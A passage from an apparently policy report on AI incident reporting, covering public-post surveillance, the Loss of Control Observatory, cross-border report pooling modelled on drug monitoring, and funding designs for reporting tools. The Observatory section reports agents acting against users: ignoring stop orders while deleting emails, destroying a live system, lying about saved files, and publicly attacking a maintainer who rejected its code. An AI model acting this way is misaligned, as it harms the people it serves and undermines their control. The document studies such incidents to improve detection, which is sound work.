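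This approach could help detect the biased hiring tool, since rejected women would only have to complain, not see the pattern themselves, and the employer would have to disclose how many women applied. A chatbot's host would have more trouble comparing users by age or sex, because users often don't state these details and collecting them would create a privacy risk. It could instead compare model versions, languages or payment connectors, if the developer supplied each one's share of use. Analysts have to choose the groups in advance, so they still need to read reports to notice kinds of harm nobody has thought to test for.

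### Look for harms that nobody has reported

Everything described so far is passive surveillance, in which the host waits for others to send reports. Active surveillance means searching records, logs or public posts for harms that nobody has reported. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance and medical records, which also show how many patients took a drug. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer searching its own logs, as Anthropic did in July 2026.

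Outsiders usually can't see those logs, but they can read public posts. Dai and colleagues analyzed 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, dated between December 2022 and November 2025. They used software to find recurring themes without a preset list of themes, then tracked how common each one was over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. A real-time version of the method could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

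OpenAI's study found that only 1.9% of messages were about companionship or social and emotional issues. The two findings are compatible because a small share of messages can matter a great deal to the people who send them.

People post about what they think is worth mentioning. Posts about basic uses of ChatGPT declined even as the number of users grew, probably because those uses no longer seemed new. Posts about a fault may likewise decline only because people have become used to it.

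### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory searches public posts for AI systems that act against their users' or developers' wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its methods and first results.

The Observatory was built to find "scheming", which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. For example, an agent might secretly get around a restriction and then lie about it. The Observatory also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop. It could therefore count a harmless lie about having saved a file, but it would not count a chatbot's honest mistake about a medicine, however much harm the mistake did.

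| Stage | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search of X finds posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap language model removes clearly irrelevant posts and keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its screenshots and gives a score from 0 to 9. Posts need at least 5, and experiments don't count | 895 posts |
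| Removing duplicates | Software groups posts about the same event, and people check the most widely shared cases | 698 incidents |

A claim without evidence scores at most 2. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that looks more like misaligned or covert behaviour than an ordinary error, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 requires verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. The model is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

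Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Almost three quarters therefore only just qualified, and a minimum score of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not told it to do anything like this. In other cases, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop, and Claude Code destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that poor understanding of instructions may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming does.

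The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month (12 October to 12 November 2025) to 319 in the last (9 February to 12 March 2026). This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

As an error check, the researchers compared nine language models' scores for 52 posts with those of two experts. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, with larger disagreements counting more heavily. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus.

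This shows the model can apply the scale about as consistently as a person. It doesn't show how many of the 698 incidents are real, because the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified. In the full collection, only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave 0.2% of the screened posts a score that high, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false, or roughly 40%. A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Experts could estimate it by scoring a random sample of the 895 without seeing the model's scores. They would also need to score a sample of rejected posts to estimate how many real incidents the Observatory misses.

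But false reports alone would not explain the rise. If the model made mistakes at a constant rate, the number of mistakes would have grown 1.7 times, as the number of screened posts did, not 4.9 times.

The evidence has other weaknesses. People can fake screenshots, and the researchers did not contact every poster. Some of the published examples rely partly on an AI's "confession" to its user, like the one in the double-payment report. X has many users who work in technology, and they are more likely to post about a coding agent than about a chatbot in a care home. Even they may be unable to share what happened at work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count. They recommend checking posts against experiments, developers' logs and official reports.

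Sources disagree about when the Observatory started. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gives November, while Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* says it was set up in February 2026. According to the Centre's own paper, the data begin on 12 October 2025.

The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Daily News, an anonymous summary, reports 306 for July, a rise of about 94% from June, and a running total of 1,664 by August. Those figures imply 158 incidents in June.

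The Observatory found about 10 incidents a day both in July and in the period that ended on 12 March, but only about 5 a day in June. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) and other coverage called July a record, which may be true of calendar months. If the Observatory's methods stayed the same, incidents fell by about half after the winter and then returned to their earlier level rather than climbing steadily.

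The OECD's entry also shows how press-based databases can lose information. Its monitor found a news article about the Observatory and recorded more than 300 incidents as a single entry.

### More misbehaviour, more use or more posting?

The monthly count depends on how much people use AI agents, how often the agents misbehave per hour of use, how often users post about it, and how many of those posts the Observatory finds. A 4.9-fold rise is the product of changes in all four.

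Suppose posting became 1.3 times as common, as negative posts about AI in general did, and the Observatory found the same share of relevant posts throughout. If the use of agents tripled, misbehaviour per hour of use rose by about 26%, because 4.9 / (3 × 1.3) is 1.26. If use grew fivefold, misbehaviour per hour fell by about 25%. It stayed the same if use grew about 3.8-fold. The threefold and fivefold figures are invented, and outsiders don't have the real one.

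Increased use is probably a large part of the explanation. Between November 2025 and March 2026, developers released OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, and several new models suited to agent work. People were giving access to their email, code and servers to software that had previously only answered questions. An agent with that access has many more opportunities to misbehave, and users are more likely to screenshot its mistakes. But the releases could also have raised or lowered the rate of misbehaviour.

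If use grows fivefold while misbehaviour per hour stays constant, five times as many people are affected, and the host should plan for five times as many cases. But the higher count would not be evidence that newer models are less obedient.

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More use | Monthly agent-hours from developers, by model and permissions |
| More misbehaviour per hour | The same set of realistic tasks run on old and new models, and a monthly check of a random sample of logs using fixed criteria |
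| More posting | A regular survey that asks a random sample of users whether an agent disobeyed them and whether they posted about it |
| A change in detection | The same old posts scored again whenever the search terms or scoring model change |

The sample of logs would be the most informative because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing or posting about an incident. Developers would have to draw the sample, and an outside evaluator would check how they did it. The test tasks are easier for outsiders to run, but models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss-of-control incidents. The Observatory should also ask for agent-hours, because the rate of serious incidents can't be calculated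 from a list of them alone.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and the publicity may explain the July rise by making people more likely to post about their own agents. The Centre could test this without help from developers. If the daily count was already high in the first three weeks of July, the publicity can't have caused the increase.

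## Connect national systems across borders

AI companies sell the same model almost everywhere, but a national host sees only the reports that reach it. The screening rule that drug regulators use requires at least three reports before a product counts as a signal. Suppose a faulty update injures people in ten countries, and eight of them receive one report each while the other two receive two each. No country would have the three reports the rule requires, even though there are twelve in total.

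Medical researchers faced this problem with vanishing bile duct syndrome, a rare drug reaction in which the small ducts that drain the liver disappear. Earlier studies drew mainly on the American drug database, and each covered only some classes of drugs. *Drug-Associated Vanishing Bile Duct Syndrome* used the World Health Organization (WHO) global database because its wider range of countries, patients and prescribing habits is especially useful for studying a rare reaction.

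An AI model developed in one country can run on computers in a second and do harm in a third, as the nonprofit The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* points out in its account of a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts. When AI agents targeted Australia's Medicare portal and Canada's national library in 2026, neither government had an obvious place to look for the other's case.

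### How Uppsala pools the world's drug reports

The WHO started its drug-monitoring programme in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in many countries. Ten years later it handed the daily work to a foundation in Sweden, now called the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, but kept control of policy.

Each member country has a national centre that collects reports from doctors, patients and companies. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre asks the national centres to send it these reports at least quarterly, according to its *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. The reports must be compatible with E2B, an international standard for the fields in a case report. The shared database, VigiBase, uses one dictionary for medicines and another for reactions, so a painkiller sold under thirty brand names counts as one drug. In return, members can search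 reports from all members, and they get software, training and early notice of possible dangers.

EU law requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to send data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO on behalf of EU countries. EMA has done so since 2017 and revised the conditions with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in 2020 to fit European privacy law, according to its *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*.

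VigiBase held 44 million reports in January 2026. Contributing countries have 99% of the world's population and include both the United States and China, but coverage is uneven. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that, excluding Covid-19 vaccines, 44% of the reports came from the Americas and under 2% from Africa. After removing duplicates, the study found matches in VigiBase for only 55% of the reports in the FDA's drug database. In Japan's database, 92% of the reports had no match in VigiBase or either of the two American databases checked. Some of the unmatched reports may be in VigiBase in a form that the matching software failed to recognise.

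Access to the data depends on who requests it. Member countries use Uppsala's search software and can request more complicated searches for free. Companies and researchers can buy an extract after Uppsala has vetted them. The extract leaves out the written account of the case, the patient's medical history and the laboratory results. It also gives age groups instead of ages and regions instead of countries, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *VigiBase Extract Case Level*. The public can see summary figures, but Uppsala warns against using them to compare medicines.

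The Centre now pays for itself, mainly by selling its drug dictionary, which began as an index of every medicine mentioned in the reports. Under the 1978 agreement, Sweden provided the facilities and the WHO contributed to the medical director's salary and the cost of distributing results, according to WHO's *Other collaboration* (2002). The Centre had about 25 staff in 2002 and has around 200 now. Its fees for data only recover costs, and it takes no other outside money except project grants, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Scientifically and financially independent*.

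An AI body could try to copy this by selling a dictionary of models, versions, apps and tools. It would need public money first, as Uppsala did, because few companies will buy the dictionary until regulators ask for reports that use it. It should also sell to the many businesses that build on AI models, because if a few large developers provided most of its income, it would depend on the companies whose faults it was supposed to find.

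Keeping the Centre legally separate from the WHO may also help. The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026 (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *The United States has officially left WHO*). Just Security notes that the withdrawal may not be valid, because Congress made payment of outstanding dues a condition of leaving and the country still owed at least $133 million. VigiBase includes the public versions of the FDA's drug and vaccine databases, which Uppsala could keep copying even if the formal exchange stopped, as long as the FDA kept publishing them.

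### What exists for AI

AI has a shared format and a shared collection of news stories, but no worldwide exchange of official reports like Uppsala's.

The shared format is the OECD's common reporting framework of February 2025, which has 29 criteria. It is meant as an international benchmark, but no country has to use it. The experts at the December 2025 meeting wanted international institutions to write guidance on how to apply it. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues still listed harmonising reporting duties across jurisdictions as future work.

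The OECD's news-based incident monitor was still adding entries in the second half of 2026, but it can't include the confidential reports that developers send to the EU or California.

The EU has the only binding exchange of incident reports. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident must immediately notify the Commission. The Commission will receive few of these notifications until the delayed rules on high-risk systems apply. Reports about the most powerful general-purpose models already go directly to the AI Office, which in effect pools them for 27 countries. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

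National AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which until recently was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network mainly works on testing. The Future Society wants it to help develop compatible standards for incident reports. The institutes have the technical knowledge for this, but most of them can't compel companies to report anything, and they rely on companies' goodwill for early access to models.

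Countries are building their own systems. India, for example, has announced a national AI incident database. The longer governments wait to agree on a common record format, the more databases they will have to convert.

### Three ways to share

Governments could put full reports in one international database, as medicine nearly does. They could keep full reports in national databases and link those databases through a short common record. Or they could exchange only alerts about severe events.

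| | One international database | Linked national databases | Severe alerts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Most of each report | A short record, with more on request | A warning within hours or days |
| Ability to find a rare fault | Best | Nearly as good, if the records can be matched | Poor |
| National security secrecy | Governments leave out sensitive cases entirely | A host can share the fault and withhold who was using the system | The gravest events may be the most secret |
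| Trade secrets | Foreign officials can read how a product works | The record needs only the product and its behaviour | Little to reveal |
| Privacy law | Regular transfers of personal data need a legal basis | Most records need no personal data | Little conflict |
| US–China rivalry | Both are unlikely to join | Each could choose which records to share | The best chance of including both |

No design will make a government disclose a failure in its own intelligence agency's AI, but rival governments may accept a narrower duty to report. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires them to report reactor accidents that could spread dangerous radiation to other countries, but leaves reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI agreement could similarly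 require reports on commercial systems and leave reports on military systems voluntary, though this distinction would be harder to maintain because the same model may serve both purposes.

**Trade secrets.** *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in financial markets to which only regulators would report. It would record percentages instead of amounts and leave out all dates, so that nobody could identify the firm involved. It would cover trades by AI that moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. The paper tests the idea on 2,999 synthetic incidents, which shows that software can sort such records but not that regulators could match real ones.

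Leaving out the dates is a serious problem because nobody could tell when two countries had reported the same event. One of the main examples is 5 August 2024, when Japanese and American shares fell sharply and an International Monetary Fund official suggested that AI-driven trading might have contributed. If Tokyo and Washington each filed an undated report about that day, the two reports could not be linked. It would be better to let the national hosts see the dates and remove them from anything the hosts publish.

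Analysts rarely need a user's conversation to notice that the same fault has appeared in two countries. The conversation can therefore stay with the national host, which makes privacy law easier to satisfy. If foreign investigators need it later, the two countries can arrange a one-time transfer. When there are few cases, the shared record can still identify someone, so it should use age groups, as Uppsala does.

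National systems will be hardest to connect between the United States and China because the two are rivals. Both share drug reaction reports through VigiBase, but those reports have almost no military value. A description of how to bypass the safeguards on one country's AI model would be useful to the other's intelligence services until the developer fixed the flaw. Shared records should therefore describe the harm and leave out the method. There is also no obvious host for these records, since China doesn't belong to the OECD and was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes.

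Some experts at the December 2025 meeting wanted common definitions and coordinated enforcement, because companies can otherwise take advantage of the country with the weakest rules. Others doubted that countries with such different capacities and attitudes to risk would agree. The Future Society recommends making national systems compatible but not identical. This approach favours linking databases among countries that trust one another. A separate channel for severe alerts could include countries outside that group. Severe alerts alone would not be enough, because the faults for which pooling reports matters most look minor in each country.

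### One fault reported in two countries

In a hypothetical case, hospitals use AI agents to reorder medicines. After an update to the underlying model, the agents start cancelling standing orders whenever a supplier's website returns an error. A ward in Munich runs out of a drug and a patient becomes seriously ill, while a pharmacist in Sacramento notices the missing orders in time.

The Munich case is a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, so the developer reports it to the AI Office. California doesn't require anyone to report the Sacramento case, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. If an American hub exists by then, the pharmacist sends it a voluntary report. The OECD's terms classify the Munich case as an incident and the Sacramento case as a hazard, so an analyst who searches both databases for "incidents" may find only the Munich case.

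| Field | Munich | Sacramento | What the shared record needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report number | EU-417 | US-88120 | A prefix for the country or region, plus the number of any earlier report on the same event |
| App | A German product | An American product | The name, though it won't match here |
| Model and version | Given by the developer | Added by the app's operator | An entry from a shared dictionary |
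| Tool | Ordering connector | The same connector | An entry from the same dictionary |
| Behaviour | Cancelled orders after an error | "Our orders vanished" | A code from a shared list, plus a sentence of text |
| Date of event | 5 June | Between 4 and 8 June | The earliest and latest possible dates |
| Outcome | One patient seriously ill | No harm; a pharmacist intervened | The facts, with each country's legal label kept separately |
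| Full report | AI Office | American hub | A contact who can open it |

The Commission's template identifies a product by its number in an EU database, which doesn't help match a European report to an American one. The two reports match on the model version, tool, behaviour and date.

Uppsala's matching software shows how to weigh such fields. It counts a match on a rare detail as stronger evidence of a link than a match on a common one, as Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1% of all AI reports involve this model version. An unrelated report then has a 1% chance of matching Munich's on that field, so a match multiplies the odds of a real link by 100. If the tool appears in 0.5% of reports (a factor of 200), the behaviour in 2% (50) and that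 week in 2% (50), the four matches together multiply the odds by 50 million. If one pair of reports in a million describes the same fault, the odds are now 50 to 1 that these two do.

| Field missing from one record | Odds that the reports describe the same fault |
|---|---|
| None | 50 to 1 |
| Date | 1 to 1 |
| Model version | 1 to 2 |
| Tool | 1 to 4 |

The real odds would be lower, because the fields are not independent. For example, many reports name a new version just after its release, so version and date partly overlap. Uppsala's software corrects for similar overlaps between drugs and reactions. Even so, the table shows why a shared record needs more than the OECD's mandatory criteria, which omit the date and the product.

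Finding two reports of the same occurrence is a different task from linking two occurrences of one fault. If the developer had reported the Munich patient to both the EU and the United States, combining the reports would count that patient twice. Citing the earlier report's number in the later one prevents this, but only if the numbers are unique. Barrett and colleagues found that different countries had sometimes used the same number for unrelated cases. They therefore accepted only numbers with a recognised country prefix, and linked about 65,000 pairs in a database of some 36 million reports.

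Removing details to protect patients makes duplicate reports harder to match. VigiBase no longer contains patients' initials, and even a person can't recognise some true duplicates from the global version alone. When Uppsala's new software flags two reports as duplicates, it is right 54% of the time for drugs, compared with 41% for the old software, and 92% of the time for vaccines. An AI host should therefore treat a match as a reason to contact whoever holds the full report.

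The old software also made far more mistakes with some countries than with others. It measured how rare a drug was by worldwide figures, so when a medicine was common in one African country but rare elsewhere, reports from unrelated patients there looked like duplicates. Removing the suspected duplicates would have cut that country's 19,042 reports to 13,363. A doctor checked 15 of the suspected pairs and found no real duplicates. The new software uses each country's own figures and would leave 18,756 reports. An AI exchange that measured rarity mostly by American reports could make the same mistake with an app popular only in Kenya, and merge separate Kenyan complaints.

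## Use challenge funds and prizes to build the missing tools

Many suppliers sell web forms and databases, but a host will have more trouble finding software that distinguishes new AI faults from known ones, catches forged reports without rejecting honest ones, or links related reports from different countries. Companies have little reason to develop these tools on their own, because the only customers would be a handful of public agencies, most of which are not operating yet. A funder can pay for development in several ways, which differ mainly in when the money is paid and who bears the loss if the tool doesn't work.

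### Who takes the risk

A challenge fund awards grants to the applicants with the best proposals for solving a stated problem, and the grants pay for the work. An inducement prize goes only to whoever reaches a stated result first or best, whatever method they use. With milestone payments, the funder sets the sums in advance and pays each one when a developer reaches the next target. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if somebody makes one that works. In ordinary procurement, an agency hires a supplier to deliver something the agency can already describe.

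| Method | When the funder pays | Who loses if the tool fails | Reporting task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge fund | During the work | Mostly the funder | Early research, such as how to tell that two vague complaints describe one fault |
| Inducement prize | After someone succeeds | The entrants | A measurable problem with many possible solutions, such as spotting forgeries |
| Milestone payments | After each target | Both, depending on how far the work got | A tool that needs a year or two of development |
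| Advance purchase commitment | On delivery of a working product | The developer | A tool that several agencies want and nobody sells |
| Procurement | On delivery, or as the work proceeds | Depends on the contract | Forms, storage and secure access |

Suppose a tool costs £200,000 to develop and a team thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning. The prize must be worth at least £1 million for entering to make financial sense, and the team also needs £200,000 that it can afford to lose. A grant of £200,000 would attract the same team, but the funder would pay even if the tool never worked.

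Challenge Works (2026), a British organisation that designs prizes for funders, reviewed the research on when to use contracts, grants or prizes. The review starts from a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright, in which contracts and grants suit predictable work. Prizes suit problems that are neither routine nor highly speculative, especially when the funder can't tell what the research will cost.

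On this reasoning, most of a reporting system should be procured, and only the software for matching, checking and sorting reports is uncertain enough to justify a competition. Prizes cannot provide the usage data that developers hold or the legal protection that only legislators can grant.

### What remained after the prize money

Research on prizes is much stronger on theory than on evidence of what prizes achieve. Challenge Works, which has run more than 100 prizes and has an interest in their success, concedes that few studies convincingly show what would have happened without the prize.

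Teams competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight spent more than $100 million. That is a bargain for the funder but less of one for everyone else, because competing teams often solve the same problems in secret. The winning craft flew in 2004, but Virgin Galactic, which licensed the technology, did not begin commercial flights until 2023.

The US military's Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles led more directly to a product. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, but five did in 2005. The winning team's leader later led Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. The competition identified capable people, and then Google, one of the world's richest companies, paid for many more years of work. No company has a similar reason to fund a better incident database.

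The most useful evidence on what happens afterwards comes from foreign aid. *Rising to the Challenge* (Brown, Gould and Stott, 2020) assessed six of the 13 prizes that a UK aid programme ran between 2014 and 2019. All six paid out, and four had made at least some of the expected contribution to development by the time of the award. Overall, the prizes offered about the same value for money as grants.

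A prize in Ghana asked for ways to get value from gas cylinders that the government planned to recall. Seven entrants won awards for partial solutions, but nobody could use them because the government had still not carried out the recall some time after the prize closed. Another prize in Ghana asked local authorities to improve their own sanitation, so the entrants would use the results themselves. All 17 participants made progress, including the eight that won no money in the final stage.

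Brown and colleagues showed that prizes helped new ideas through their early shortage of money and skills, but could not show that the prizes helped products reach the market. They followed the prizes for at most a year after the awards, which was too short to show how many products lasted. Their team also worked within the programme it was assessing, although it reported the failures clearly. EvalForward's *Agricultural innovation challenges* describes a similar problem with farming prizes that lasted 12 to 18 months from research to evaluation. Most entrants were young ventures that could not have shown large-scale results in that time.

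An advance purchase commitment avoids the missing-customer problem by securing a buyer first. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries at a guaranteed price. Manufacturers supplied the vaccines, which went into wide use. The vaccines were already close to ready, so the case is better evidence that these commitments can get a product made and delivered than that they can get one invented.

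For software, the closest precedent is the Netflix Prize. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team that improved its predictions of film ratings by 10%, measured on data the entrants had not seen. Netflix never deployed the full winning system because its engineers decided the extra accuracy wasn't worth the work of installing it, but it did adopt two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. A host could easily end up with a winning tool that is too awkward to run, after discarding a simpler one a year earlier.

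### What the existing programmes have paid for

None of the five programmes in the table appears to have paid for a service that receives AI incident reports.

| Programme | Money | Who can apply | What winners receive | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund | £5 million | Researchers at universities and nonprofits, in the UK or abroad | £50,000 to £200,000, monthly in arrears | Closed |
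| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | The government promised open rounds from spring 2026 | One contract of £10.5 million is closely tied to the fund | Listed as active in July |
| Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Researchers in any relevant discipline | £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power | Closed |
| AI Airlock | £3.6 million for 2026–2029 | Device makers, academics and developers | A testing plan and expert help | Open |
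| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Applicants responding to calls on set topics | Research grants | Spending what remains on narrow projects |

The UK's AI Security Institute has come closest, by supporting two pieces of research. One is the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for incidents in public posts but takes no reports. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call its method a prototype and ask for further investment. The other is Carl Macrae's work at the University of Nottingham on ways to investigate and learn from AI safety incidents. The institute funded it with a grant from a separate scheme for research on risks to society, which chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Macrae's work could help a future host investigate reports, but somebody else would have to pay for the host.

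**The Challenge Fund.** Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the fund's total as £5 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, proposals must be for research that would not happen without the money. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest, and successful applicants then develop a full proposal with one of the institute's researchers. A company that makes reporting software can't apply on its own. £200,000 would pay perhaps two engineers for a year.

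The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) also announced monthly payments instead of a single payment at the end, to help smaller organisations with cash flow. Under the old terms, a winner would have had to finance the whole project first, much like someone competing for a prize. Monthly payment in arrears is easier to manage, though a team still has to cover the first month's wages.

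In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the AI Assurance Innovation Fund for tools that check whether AI systems are safe and work as intended. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026. In January, DSIT signed a four-year contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which specialises in measurement, to run a Centre for AI Measurement. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) puts the contract at £10.5 million before tax and says the department awarded it without competition because there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

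DSIT has not said whether the £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million. If it does, only £500,000 is left for everyone else. In July 2026, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the fund's spending in the future tense.

The centre's work includes new methods for testing AI systems and support for companies that develop assurance products. Incident reporting isn't mentioned, though a tool for checking reports might qualify as assurance. The contract's performance targets include at least three research outputs a year and at least three events. The centre could meet all its targets even if nobody used the tools it helped develop.

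**The Alignment Project** funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. A team that had kept its staff together for the summer round would have needed other funding.

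The AI Airlock is the most promising place to try out a reporting tool, at least for medicine. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) uses it to work with manufacturers on the problems of regulating AI medical devices. It took four products in its pilot and seven in its second phase, which received 51 applications, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The pilot found that devices need continued monitoring after sale because their performance can change and users can come to rely on them too much.

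A third phase opened on 6 October 2026, focusing mainly on post-market surveillance (watching for problems once a device is in use). MHRA's *AI Airlock* says that academics and developers of related products can apply as well as device makers. A separate Airlock for AI in mental health began taking applications in November. The programme gets £1.2 million a year until 2029, which the MHRA says will free it from yearly budget cycles. The agency also runs Yellow Card, the British counterpart of MedWatch, so it could itself use a tool that did well in the Airlock.

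*PRECISE-AI*, a programme run by the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, aims to build tools that detect when a clinical AI model becomes less accurate in use. Doctors currently have to notice this themselves. Such tools could find faults that nobody would report.

The AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, none of which concerns incident reporting. The closest is a grant to Apollo Research for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming.

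### The ZEW proposal for milestone payments

Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, a proposal from the German economics institute ZEW, want the EU to pay for breakthroughs that make generative AI safer. They argue that developers gain a great deal from more capable models but bear only a fraction of the cost when a model causes harm, so they invest too little in safety. Their proposed programme would work as follows:

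1. The EU defines a series of milestones, such as a level of factual accuracy when a user asks for facts.
2. It announces a reward for each milestone in advance.
3. The first developer whose model reaches a milestone gets the reward, and everyone can compete for the next one.

Developers could use any method to reach the milestones. Rehse and colleagues compare the milestones to the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its size and training data. Investors put billions into AI partly because those laws made progress predictable. The hope is that milestones would lead developers to a similarly predictable route to safety.

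Setting the reward is difficult because only the developers know what the work would cost, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues propose asking a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the most they would pay for AI chips. The EU then offers each developer chips at the price named by another developer that gave a similar answer about the reward. A developer that exaggerates the reward it needs is matched with companies whose plans really are more expensive. Those companies probably value chips more, so the developer that exaggerated is offered a higher price. The method fails if developers don't understand it or if they agree on their answers beforehand.

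Some of this carries over to reporting tools. The incentive problem is similar because most of the benefit of a good incident database goes to people who will never pay for it. Paying for results also makes sense when nobody knows the best way to match two badly written complaints. But the cost of a small software team is fairly easy to estimate, so a funder can ask for quotes instead of using the chip auction.

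The larger difference is demand. A safer model could have millions of buyers as soon as it existed, while a tool for sorting incident reports has perhaps three or four and is useless to a host that receives no reports. A milestone based only on test scores could therefore reward a tool that nobody uses. At least one payment should depend on a host's staff using the tool in their daily work.

Awarding the prize to the first entrant to meet the criteria is also a poor fit, because it favours speed, and a host gains little from having a barely adequate tool three months sooner. Challenge Works notes that rewarding the best entry by a deadline puts more weight on quality but makes judging more complicated.

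### An illustrative £3 million competition

One hypothetical design combines a challenge fund with milestone payments and a promise to buy the resulting software. The software would group incoming reports about the same fault, flag likely forgeries and put urgent reports first.

| Stage | Payments | What the teams do | Who continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four months | 10 teams at £60,000 (£600,000) | Build a prototype with practice reports | The four best on a hidden set of reports |
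| 2. Eight months | 4 teams at £250,000 (£1 million) | Improve it while hired attackers try to get forgeries through | The two best on a new hidden set |
| 3. Twelve months | 2 teams at £700,000 (£1.4 million) | Run it alongside a real host's analysts | The host picks one to buy |

At the start, each team can expect an average of £300,000, the same as if ten equal teams competed for a single £3 million prize. But nine of those ten teams would get nothing, and most universities and small companies could not take that risk. In a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) concluded that a single winner probably works better than several prizes in one contest. The design keeps two finalists anyway so that the host can compare them on its own reports and has a replacement if one team breaks up.

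The funder should secure all £3 million before the competition starts. In Innovate UK's *AI Champions*, a real staged competition, funding for the later phases still depended on approval by DSIT and the Treasury. If teams in the illustrative competition thought the later stages had only a 50% chance of happening, their expected payment would drop from £300,000 to £180,000, and some of the best teams would not enter.

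Each hidden set contains 5,000 reports: 2,000 about different faults, 1,500 duplicates of those and 1,500 forgeries. Of the genuine reports, 200 describe severe harm. The genuine reports should come from complaints that app operators have passed on with names removed, and from volunteers who have used test apps. The organisers put faults in these apps deliberately, so they know the correct answers. Both sources would be better than news stories from the existing incident databases, which language models have probably seen in training. Many of the volunteers should write in a second language.

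If the organisers generate all the forgeries with one language model, the teams will build detectors for that model's style, and those detectors would also flag honest complaints written with AI. The set should therefore include forgeries written by people and genuine reports polished by AI.

| Measure | Pass mark | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reports marked urgent | At least 196 of 200 | Missing the cases that matter most |
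| All genuine reports marked urgent | At most 15% | Marking everything urgent |
| Forgeries flagged | At least 80% | Letting everything through |
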